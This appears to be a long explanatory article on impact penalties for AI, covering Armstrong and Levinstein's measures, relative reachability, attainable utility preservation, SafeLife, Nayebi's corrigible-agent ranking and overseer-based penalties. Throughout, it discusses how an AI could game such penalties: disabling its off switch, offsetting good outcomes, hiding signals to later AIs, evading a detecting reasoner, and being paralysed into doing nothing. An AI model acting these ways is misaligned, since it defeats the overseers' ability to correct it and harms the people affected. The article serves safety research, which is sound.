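A designer can ignore the positions of atoms by describing each world with a list of broader facts. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values for every variable belong to the same cell. If V stands for a cell, the penalty is the largest change in any cell's probability:

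R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

A toy version can use two yes-or-no variables from the office with the spam problem: whether the mail server is running at noon, and whether a technician visits that day. These give four cells, filled in below with invented probabilities.

| Cell | AI stays off | AI sorts the mail | AI switches off the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server running, no visit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
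| Server running, visit | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Server down, visit | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Server down, no visit | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Largest difference from the first column (R) | | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Sum of the differences | | 0.02 | 1.88 |

The penalty for switching off the server is 90 times the penalty for sorting the mail, although nobody told the AI that outages are bad.

Two variables would hardly restrain a superintelligence, so Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions, varied enough that the AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure them, because the AI works from its own estimates. The variables don't have to matter in themselves either. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the example of the moon, whose disappearance would be a large impact even to someone who cared only about its effects on other things. But the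 designer has to leave out anything that depends too closely on whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. The whole county's electricity use could stay on the list if the AI's share were too small to distinguish from normal variation.

The formula itself works badly with so many variables. Suppose the office adds 28 more, each as unpredictable as a coin toss and unaffected by the AI. Every cell in the table splits into about 268 million smaller ones, and the largest difference for switching off the server falls from 0.90 to about three in a billion. The penalty practically vanishes unless the designer raises μ enormously. The earlier LessWrong post adds up the differences instead, and the sum stays at 1.88 however many such variables are added. Armstrong and Levinstein say softer versions of their maximum could also work.

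Both versions of the penalty have a ceiling, even though the general scheme requires a penalty with no upper limit. The largest difference can't exceed 1, and the sum can't exceed 2. Switching off the server already gives a sum of 1.88, so destroying the whole office would add little to the AI's penalty.

The choice of variables also matters. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions very slightly tilt the Earth's balance, which over a billion years moves the planets far from their expected orbits. Measured by mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. The designer therefore needs some idea of what people care about, as well as a list of large physical objects. Naiff and Goel think this is still easier than fully specifying human values, because people who disagree about whether an invasion is good will agree that it is a large change.

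A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that a coarse-grained penalty would make an AI seek power. To keep every variable on its expected path, the AI might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its own butterfly effects. Comparing predictions weakens this incentive, since effects the AI can't foresee add nothing to its penalty, but an AI that can foresee them would still have the incentive.

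### Would anyone notice the AI?

The other measures try to avoid a fixed list of variables. One starts from what people would learn by finding out that the AI was on. A person who plays against the chess computer Deep Blue can't predict its moves but can predict the result, because the machine's goal is the most useful fact to know about the game. If an AI has little impact, knowing about it should be much less useful. Armstrong and Levinstein propose taking a large set of utility functions u′ and many sets of background facts S, and finding the case where the AI makes the most difference:

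R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|.

An AI could help choose a set of utility functions that would probably cover everything people might care about. But the designer would have to exclude any function whose value depends directly on whether the AI is on, and put the others on a common scale, since doubling every value in a utility function doubles the difference without changing the preferences it represents. The formula also compares only averages, and nearly all of them could be left unchanged by the lottery that jessicata described as a flaw in Armstrong's satisficer, in which agents with opposite goals compete for control of the world.

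The LessWrong post suggests a related test of whether the AI changes which facts are important. Normally, who the next US president will be matters more than whether some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could take control of a human mind. If a superintelligence planned to seize power this year, the second fact would matter more. An AI would find it very hard to take over if it could use only facts that were already important, and only to the extent that they already mattered.

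Another measure treats an undetectable AI as a low-impact one. If a person lived in London in the 19th century and no trace of them remains, they probably had little impact. The AI therefore imagines an ideal reasoner that examines the world, perhaps 50 years from now, and tries to work out whether the AI was ever on. An ideal reasoner with all the data might always succeed, so Armstrong and Levinstein ask how much data it would need. It receives a growing random sample until the evidence is expected to favour one answer by more than ten to one. An AI that reorganised the world would leave traces everywhere, and a small sample would reveal it. (Their formula sets R equal to the fraction of the data needed, which must be a slip, because it gives a well-hidden AI the largest penalty. One minus that fraction would work.)

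In the online discussion *Reduced impact AI no back channels*, a reader objected that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last one putting everything back. The reply was that it would have to recreate 49 years of art, engineering and human memories well enough to fool a reasoner more intelligent than itself. It would also have to replace the light that had already left the solar system. The reader then suggested that the AI might let a comet break up into a dust cloud that hid the Earth from the rest of the universe. Examining the whole period instead of a single moment would make such tricks harder. But the measure would still detect only evidence of harm, so it would not penalize an AI that could do something terrible without leaving a trace.

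The most abstract proposal measures only how probability is spread across the possible worlds and ignores what those worlds contain. Without a powerful AI, the future could go in many directions. If an AI is steering the world towards a goal, the probability may concentrate on a few outcomes, which would change the distribution's variance or the number and height of its peaks. The KL divergence used in training language models won't work here, because it is infinite whenever one distribution rules out something the other allows, and the two worlds always differ in whether the AI was turned on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest other measures of distance that stay finite, but leave open whether these would work.

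They acknowledge that an AI could match the shape and still transform the world. In the office example, it could assign the first column's probabilities to the cells in reverse order, so that there was a 0.90 probability that the server was down and nobody visited. The four numbers would be the same as before, but the server would almost never be running.

### Setting the dial

Even with a good measure of impact, the designer has to choose μ. In the toy office, doing nothing scores 0, sorting the mail scores 98 − 0.01μ, and switching off the server scores 99 − 0.90μ. The AI sorts the mail if μ is between about 1.1 and 9,800. If μ is higher, the AI does nothing, and if μ is lower, it switches off the server.

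A designer who didn't know these numbers could start with a very high μ and reduce it until the AI did something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein think this isn't especially safe. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip the useful range. This can happen when the harmless plan has nearly as much impact as the dangerous one. If R for sorting the mail were 0.89 instead of 0.01, the safe range would run only from 100 to about 110. A designer who started at 1,000 and kept halving μ would see no activity at 125, and at 62.5 the AI would switch off the server.

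There may also be no safe range at all. If the AI visibly does anything, the news could affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. Suppose this gives every visible action an R of 0.90. The AI then does nothing when μ is above 110, and switches off the server when it is below, because that plan now costs no more than sorting and stops one more message. In general, some value of μ will select the safe plan over both the dangerous one and doing nothing only if

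u(safe) / R(safe) > u(dangerous) / R(dangerous).

The safe plan must achieve more for each unit of impact. A better way of turning the dial won't help if it doesn't.

Naiff and Goel add that designers may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that they don't. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust a similar dial automatically, raising it after observed harm and lowering it otherwise. Their guarantee limits only the long-run rate of harm, so it doesn't protect against a single irreversible disaster.

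### Exempting the answer

People want an AI to have some large effects, such as curing a disease. Armstrong and Levinstein think these are easier to specify than all the effects people don't want, so a designer could exempt the wanted effects from the penalty.

The simplest exemption is for whatever the AI sends through one output channel. A second system stands ready to send a random message if the AI stays off, so that any message O could also appear without the AI. The penalty then compares only worlds with the same message:

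R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|.

The AI's penalty excludes what people do after reading O but still covers any other influence, such as escaping from its box. This leaves the message as the only route for influence, and it can still be very dangerous. In the discussion about back channels, readers suggested that an AI asked to aim a laser at a comet could direct a fragment at a city, or hide a signal to a later AI in its output. Limiting the message to the bits that the task requires would leave less room for this, but even a short answer can be harmful.

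### Conditioning on success

The designer could exempt a successful result instead of a particular message. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that picks one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector that picks if the AI is absent. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares only worlds that contain this announcement. The random selector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the winner, so the AI can pick it without penalty, provided that everything else looks as it would after a lucky guess.

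If the AI matched these lucky worlds exactly, no outcome could become more than 1,000 times as likely as it was without the AI. A quantiliser that chooses from the top 0.1% of ordinary actions gives the same guarantee, and both methods fail when success without the AI is too unlikely. Suppose a random message would contain a cure for a disease one time in a trillion, and the staff would announce a cure by mistake one time in a million. Only about one in a million of the worlds with an announcement would contain a real cure, so causing a false announcement would be the least disruptive way to succeed by the AI's measure. In the stocks example, with the same rate of mistakes, about 99.9% of announcements would be true.

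### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein's last method combines two small impacts into a large one. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if someone supplies the right x- and y-coordinates. A low-impact AI wouldn't supply both, because saving the planet is an enormous change. So the designers build two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice has to find x, but its goal and its penalty cover only worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the y-coordinate is almost certainly wrong, so giving the right x changes very little. If each coordinate has 1,000 possible settings and any missing coordinate is set at random, Alice raises the probability of a hit from one in a million to one in a thousand. Bob finds y on the assumption that Alice is off. In fact both are on, so the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

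This scheme, set out in the post *High impact from low impact*, doesn't depend on fooling Alice, though some readers objected that a clever AI would see through the trick. Alice can be almost certain that Bob is on and still give the right answer, because it cares only about the worlds where Bob is off.

Another reader found a more serious problem. In the worlds that Alice cares about, the asteroid hits the Earth, so harm that would come later hardly counts. Alice could start a Ponzi scheme to buy more computers, and accept money only from people who wouldn't ask for it back before the asteroid hit. It would expect the asteroid to arrive before the scheme collapsed, but Bob's coordinate would save the planet, and the investors would lose their money.

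In a comment on Armstrong's post *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether the designers could safely ask for "the correct x-coordinate". If they already had a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they could give the problem to an AI that only did mathematics. But if the AI had to work out the physics itself, it might find a number that affected the world in a way they hadn't intended.

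The post *High impact from low impact continued* describes what it calls a critical flaw, which is that Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something entirely different if Bob is on. Alice's penalty would cover only the first case. The post suggests a test in which another superintelligence examines Alice's output without knowing which condition the penalty ignores. If that superintelligence can tell from the output that Bob matters, Alice loses points. A robot that behaved the same way in both cases would then probably be safe, though the post says the idea still has flaws.

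The scheme also fails if the AIs can move around and meet. Alice's goal concerns only worlds where Bob is off, so its behaviour would become undefined if it saw Bob working. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped Alice could instead learn general concepts of low impact, such as not taking over the world, and apply them whether or not Bob was on. But the rule "do nothing if Bob is off, and start a nuclear war if Bob is on" also counts as low impact in every world Alice considers. They knew of no easy way to distinguish such an artificial rule from a natural one.

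## Can side effects be penalised as the AI acts?

Armstrong and Levinstein's measures compare whole futures, so they need a far better model of the world than any AI has. From 2018, researchers worked on a smaller version of the problem, using simulated worlds simple enough for a computer to work out every outcome. At each step, they reduced a learning agent's reward for whatever it had just changed.

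### Learning in a grid world

A grid world is a simple setting for reinforcement learning. The state is the position of everything on a small board. At each step, the agent moves one square in any of four directions or waits, and may receive a reward. It plays the same board thousands of times and learns the value of each action in each state, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Later rewards count for less in this total, with a reward n steps away worth δⁿ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor δ is usually just below 1.

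Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave their agents a reward of the form

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where β plays the same part as Armstrong and Levinstein's μ. The designer has to make two separate choices: the baseline, and the measure d of how far the world has moved from it. A bad choice of either can give the agent a reason to do something that nobody wants.

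### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works well as long as nothing moves except the agent. Krakovna and colleagues built a board representing a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there just as fast without touching the dish. But an eaten dish is a permanent change from the starting state, so the agent avoids the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

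An inaction baseline compares the current state of the world with the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. This baseline causes a problem on another board, where a vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

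At every step, a stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had waited instead of taking its latest action. Each change counts only once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back.

However, a stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, waiting for a step would no longer save it, so the baseline doesn't count the break as the agent's effect. To catch such effects, the designer can compare two simulated futures, one after the agent's action and one after waiting, with the agent idle from then on in both. The vase breaks only in the first. This requires an accurate model of how the world changes when the agent does nothing.

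Waiting may also be a poor standard of harmlessness. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving along a winding road, where the car would crash if the AI did nothing at any given moment. The AI would therefore not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. A better default would be to follow the road, but they know of no easy way to define such defaults for every task. Another possible default is to hand each decision to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Vanessa Kosoy proposed a baseline of this kind in 2021, though for judging an agent's performance rather than its impact.

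### Relative reachability

The designer also has to choose how to measure deviation from the baseline. One option is to measure how hard it would be to return to the baseline state, but this gives the maximum penalty after any irreversible action, however small. Once an agent has broken the eggs it needs for an omelette, it would therefore receive no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

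Relative reachability considers every possible state instead of just the baseline. Let R(x; s) be the reachability of state s from state x. This is 1 if the agent is already there, δⁿ if it needs n steps, and 0 if it can never get there. If x is the current state, x′ the baseline state and N the number of possible states, the penalty is

(1/N) × Σ max(R(x′; s) − R(x; s), 0).

This is the average, over all states, of how much harder the agent has made each one to reach. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

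A small example is a board with two rows and three columns, where the agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right. A vase stands on the square between them and breaks if the agent walks onto that square. The direct route takes two steps, and the route through the bottom row takes four. There are five possible states with the vase intact, because the agent can't stand on its square without breaking it, and six with the vase broken. The agent can reach all 11 while the vase is intact, but only six once it is broken. With δ set to 1, so that travelling time doesn't matter, the penalty for breaking the vase is 5/11, or about 0.45. The longer route incurs no penalty, because the agent can always walk back.

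Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point and every step loses 0.05. Without a penalty, the direct route scores 0.9 and the route around the vase scores 0.8, so the agent breaks the vase. With β at 0.67, the direct route scores 0.9 − 0.67 × 0.45 ≈ 0.6, so the agent goes around the vase without having to be told that vases matter.

The measure is less sensitive to the amount of damage than it appears. In a room with a hundred vases, each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach. The penalty is about 0.5 for breaking one vase, 0.75 for two, and almost exactly 1 for all hundred, so the first vase counts as much as the other 99 together. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That might correct the imbalance, but the designer would again need information about what people value.

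### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. The agent is meant to remain about as able to achieve these goals as before, without pursuing them. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) reasoned that a designer who has given an agent the wrong goal will want to correct it later. An agent that has remained able to achieve many goals can probably still achieve the right one, even if nobody has written it down.

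Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value, for auxiliary goal i, of taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up how much each value differs from the value of waiting:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|.

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so Turner and colleagues divide it by a scale, which is usually the total value of waiting, Σ Qᵢ(s, wait). The agent then maximises

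task reward − λ × penalty / scale,

where λ is the weight that β was before.

On the board with one vase, the agent could have three auxiliary goals, each worth δⁿ if the agent needs n more steps to reach it after its action. With δ at 0.99, the values for its first move are as follows.

| Auxiliary goal | If it waits | If it steps onto the vase | If it steps down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the bottom right corner | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
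| Stand below an unbroken vase | 0.980 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Be at the starting square | 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Sum of differences from waiting | | 1.000 | 0.030 |
| Divided by the scale (2.95) | | 0.339 | 0.010 |

Almost the whole penalty for breaking the vase comes from the second goal. If the agent continues to the top right, its total penalty is about 0.35 by the direct route and 0.04 by the route around the vase. With λ at 0.67, the routes score 0.67 and 0.77 respectively, so the agent again goes around the vase. Without the second goal, the first step of either route would have the same penalty, and the vase would be unprotected.

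Turner and colleagues generated each goal by giving every state a random reward, without referring to the objects they wanted to protect. As few as five such goals were enough on the board they tested. The small example suggests why. A random goal has a 5 in 11 chance of giving its highest reward to one of the five states with an intact vase, so the chance that at least one of five random goals does so is 1 − (6/11)⁵, or about 95%. The agent would then lose access to the best state for that goal by breaking the vase.

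AUP penalises increases in what the agent can achieve as well as decreases, while relative reachability penalises only decreases. Penalising increases matters if, for example, people are about to switch the agent off. Once off, the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so disabling the off switch would leave it able to achieve far more than waiting would. A penalty for decreases alone would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every change can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

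### What happened in the grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure on the sushi board, the vase board and a third board where a box blocks the way. On the third board, an agent taking the shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. An agent taking a slightly longer path pushes it to one side. Each agent played 10,000 rounds, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000. The table shows the results for relative reachability with a discount, averaged over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

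| Penalty | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Starting state baseline | 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| Inaction baseline | succeeds | 0 | succeeds |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The penalty based on whether the agent can return to the baseline state failed on the box board with all three baselines, because the agent can't undo moving the box in either direction.

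An agent with no penalty did well on two of the three boards, so those two show only that a stepwise baseline avoids problems that other penalties create. The box board is the only one where a penalty prevented damage that would otherwise have happened. The agents also had help that a real one wouldn't get. A perfect model predicted what would happen if they waited. For each penalty and board, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on a measure of true performance, which the agent never saw. Someone who had such a measure for the real world could use it as the goal.

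Turner and colleagues used five boards. On the first, an agent could push a crate into a corner on its way to the goal. On the second, it could bump into a person walking back and forth. The third had an off switch that would end the round before the agent reached the goal unless the agent disabled it within two steps. The agent was supposed to leave the switch alone and fail the task. The fourth was the vase on the belt. The fifth had a pallet moving towards a person, and the agent was supposed to leave the pallet alone. The AUP agents had 30 random auxiliary goals. Every agent in the table except the unpenalised one and the last could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

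| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, decreases only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
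| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| AUP without planning | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

Only the full version of AUP passed every test. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass them all too if it used a stepwise baseline and also penalised increases. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for measuring effects on auxiliary goals rather than on reachable states.

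The last row shows how a stepwise comparison can underestimate the effect of disabling the off switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on. With δ at 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points and being off is worth nothing. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting is worth 249 and the penalty for disabling the switch now is only 1. An agent that instead simulates waiting until the round is over compares 250 with 0 and leaves the switch alone.

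When the penalty was too large, the agents never entered the goal square, even when they could do so without damaging anything. Entering it ended the round, and with it any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals, so that step incurred the full penalty, λ. The agent's reward for the step was therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

These worlds had only dozens of states each. Calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is 121 pairs for the board with 11 states but a billion billion for a world with a billion states. The agents also couldn't write programs or build successors, so their good behaviour is little evidence of robustness.

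### A larger world: SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. In SafeLife, an agent walks around the grid and earns points by creating or removing certain cells. The grid also contains fragile patterns of green cells that don't affect the score, and damage to them counts as a side effect. Wainwright and Eckersley considered both relative reachability and AUP promising but thought they needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

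AUP soon got that test. SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent can't learn a separate random reward for each. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, generated a single auxiliary goal instead:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and collected pictures of the grid.
2. A neural network learned to compress each picture into one number, from which it could roughly reconstruct the picture. This number became the auxiliary reward, though nobody had chosen what it should represent.
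3. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could get from each situation.
4. It then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing the amount of auxiliary reward it could get. The penalty's weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

To measure side effects, the researchers compared where the green cells were at the end of each round with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

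| Task | AUP's task reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | higher | 28% as many |
| The same, with more green cells | lower | 63% as many |
| The same, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 11% higher | 39% as many |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% as many |

Wainwright and Eckersley had suggested that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the task. Here the agent sometimes did better with the penalty, perhaps because the auxiliary goal helped it learn. A simpler penalty, for every cell that differed from the starting state, prevented more damage than AUP in two of the tasks. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. This penalty had the same weakness as the starting state baseline in the sushi restaurant.

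The results depended heavily on the details. In the first task, AUP caused 28% as many side effects as the unpenalised method, but this rose to slightly more than half when the researchers repeated the task with other sets of grids. Each agent in the main comparison trained on only eight grids and was tested on the same eight. With more training grids, side effects tended to increase, although AUP still caused fewer than the unpenalised method. More auxiliary goals had helped in the small grid worlds, but in SafeLife four or eight goals did worse than one, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. When they raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

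AUP also affects only what an agent learns to do, so the agent can still cause damage while it is learning. In SafeLife, this damage did not last because the researchers could start a new round.

### Preserving the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, looked for a more principled reason to penalise lost options. They argued that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. For example, an agent that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore gave the agent a bonus based on how well it could do possible future tasks, on average. Each task was to reach a particular state, and was worth δⁿ if the agent would need n steps to reach it.

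The bonus alone brings back interference. Some future tasks involve the sushi, so the agent takes it away from the customer. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagined a second agent that had waited since the start. A task now counts as complete only when both agents have completed it, so its value is

δ^max(n, n′),

where n′ is the number of steps the second agent would need. In the second agent's world, the customer has eaten the sushi. That agent can never complete a task that involves it, so the first agent gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this rule never rewards interference in a world where actions have certain results. In such a world, the rule creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

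They chose this baseline over the stepwise one because of another example. An agent opens the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. A stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. An inaction baseline still compares the outcome with a world where the vase is intact, so the agent closes the door.

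Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both return the world to the state it would have been in without the agent. People want the agent to undo the harm it has done but not the good. A rule that only measures distance from a baseline can't distinguish the two, so a baseline that rewards closing the door may also reward putting the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues tested their method on five boards, but none had a vase that the agent could rescue and then destroy.

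On the four boards small enough to calculate the bonus exactly, the method with a baseline caused no side effects or interference. A simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state protected a vase that the agent could walk around, but failed whenever the task required something irreversible, such as collecting a coin. On the fifth board, a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. With a small neural network estimating the bonus, the agent caused 1.04 side effects per round there, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

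### Ranking low impact above the task

All these methods weigh impact against reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh any damage. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks them instead. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's design has five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. The AI waits for a person's approval before it acts.
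2. It keeps its off switch working.
3. It tells the truth.
4. It has little impact.
5. It does its task.

The fourth score is a version of AUP for an AI that can't observe everything. It uses auxiliary measures between 0 and 1, such as whether the off switch works. The AI estimates each one from its beliefs about the world, and its penalty is the average change in these estimates.

The ranking is still a weighted sum, but the weights are so far apart that a gain on a lower-ranked score can never make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. Suppose the task score can range from −B to B, and the smallest penalty above zero that the AI can incur is c. The weight on low impact must then be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task. If B is 1 and c is 0.01, it must be more than 200 times as large, so that even going from the worst task score to the best wouldn't make up for the smallest penalty.

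Nayebi proves that, in a single-round game, the best policy for such an AI is to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and keep its impact penalty at zero. It chooses whatever serves the task best only after meeting these conditions. The proof assumes that the AI always has an option with a penalty of exactly zero, which may not be true. On the board with one vase, even a harmless step had an AUP penalty of 0.01, so an agent that ranked AUP above its task would never move.

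A designer could choose auxiliary measures that ordinary actions leave unchanged, but some necessary actions might still be off limits. Krakovna and colleagues used the omelette example to argue against absolute rules of this kind, because an agent that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs, however much someone wants an omelette. The designer therefore has to include enough measures to detect the damage the AI could cause, but not so many that it can't do its job.

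Training can produce the same paralysis. In *RLVP* (2026), which penalises agents for breaking rules that a program can check, success at the task fell to zero in every run where the penalty was the only training signal. The agents learned to avoid penalties by doing nothing useful, which the paper calls the inaction trap. It recommends letting the reward for finishing the task drive the learning, and using the penalty only to influence how the agent does the task. Nayebi's design does include a task score, but it can affect the AI's choice only among options that tie on the four higher scores.

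Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, with scores that the AI has learned imperfectly. The probability that it ever acts without approval, lies or has a measurable impact is then at most a constant times its error, multiplied by

1 + 1/δ + 1/δ² + … + 1/δ^(T−1),

where T is the number of rounds. The proof also needs the gaps between the weights to be larger than anything the AI could gain in later rounds. According to Nayebi, widening the gaps can achieve this only if δ is below one third, and for higher values the design would have to limit the size of the rewards. (The limit should be stricter. The condition also involves the three highest weights, each of which is larger than the fourth, and this brings δ below one ninth.) With δ at 0.1, the sum for ten rounds is 1,111,111,111. The AI's errors would have to be less than about one part in a billion for the guarantee to mean anything,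 and an AI with this discount factor would hardly care about the future anyway.

The guarantee covers successors too, but only because Nayebi assumes that every AI the system creates inherits the same five scores. If someone has tampered with the scores, no general method can determine whether the resulting AI will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this by showing that such a method could also determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Checking behaviour over a limited number of steps is still feasible. The paper contains no experiments, and Nayebi acknowledges that measuring the impact of AI agents that use tools for hours would take much richer training data than for a short chat.

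### From auxiliary goals to overseers

Overman and Bayati have adapted AUP for language models, using a penalty whose weight adjusts itself. Calculating how well a language model could achieve dozens of auxiliary goals would be impractical, so they use scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple safety check or anything else that gives an action a number. The main AI proposes several actions, one of which must be a cautious default such as doing nothing. The penalty for action a is

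Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, default)|,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The overseers don't have to agree on what the AI should do. An action receives a large penalty if their scores for it are very different from their scores for the default.

Overman and Bayati tested this on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects. Weaker overseers restrained a stronger AI that was deliberately working against them. In MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games that records unethical choices, the method greatly reduced violations while the AI still scored well. In both tests, the violation rate was close to the researchers' target. These settings are far richer than a board with a vase, but the penalty now measures the overseers' opinions of an action instead of its effects on the world. Because it counts differences in both directions, it also discourages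 an action that every overseer considers much safer than the default. If the default for the car on the winding road is doing nothing, the overseers would score steering very differently from crashing, and the penalty would discourage the AI from staying on the road.

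## How could a capable AI satisfy an impact penalty and still do great harm?

The agents in the grid worlds could do harm by following a badly defined penalty, but they were too simple to look for ways around a good one. A more capable AI could do both. Each way of keeping the penalty low while doing harm has a proposed repair, but most of the repairs have drawbacks.

### Undoing the good with the bad

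The agent that put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt was offsetting on a small scale. Suppose a hospital AI earns 100 points for curing a patient who would otherwise have died, and its penalty uses an inaction baseline. Each day she lives past the day she would have died is a departure from that baseline and adds a penalty of perhaps half a point, so after 200 days the penalty cancels the reward. If the AI lets her die on the first of those days, it keeps nearly all its points.

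Lindner and colleagues trace this behaviour to designers rewarding the event that completes a task, such as curing a patient, but rarely the consequences that make the task worth doing, such as the patient's survival. The penalty then counts those consequences as side effects. People want an AI to undo changes it made on the way to its goal, such as opening the front door to go shopping, but not the consequences of reaching the goal.

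A stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo either kind of change, so the door stays open. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the designer could instead keep the inaction baseline and reward the AI for as long as the task stays done. For example, half a point for each day the patient lives would cancel the penalty. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the AI ignore the side effects of keeping the patient alive. Some tasks, such as filtering mail, are never done. And an AI that keeps earning points after finishing its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

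Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a map of what causes what in the AI's environment. The AI would leave in place whatever follows from achieving its goal and could undo its other effects. But someone has to supply the graph, and the method doesn't yet cover tasks without a distinct goal state.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the AI plans for a fixed period and compares the result with doing nothing during that period. It would still close the door on the way to the shop, but it would have no reason to reverse something it did years ago. They expect long-term reversals to be more harmful, because people make decisions that depend on what has changed. For example, if an AI built a dam and a town grew up below it, removing the dam would return the river to its baseline but flood the town. However, this approach doesn't count harm that appears after the period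 ends.

### Stopping other people's changes

The agent in the sushi restaurant took a dish off the belt because its penalty used the starting state as the baseline. A superintelligence with the same baseline would have a reason to prevent every birth, new building and scientific discovery, since each would make the world differ from how it was when the AI started.

An inaction baseline removes this reason to interfere only for changes that would have happened without the AI. If an AI publishes a cure, doctors will use it and researchers will build on it. None of this would have happened without the AI, so it could reduce its penalty by stopping them. Under a stepwise baseline that includes predicted effects, the AI incurs the whole penalty when it publishes and gains nothing by interfering afterwards. But the penalty might be so large that it never publishes the cure.

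### Harm that comes later

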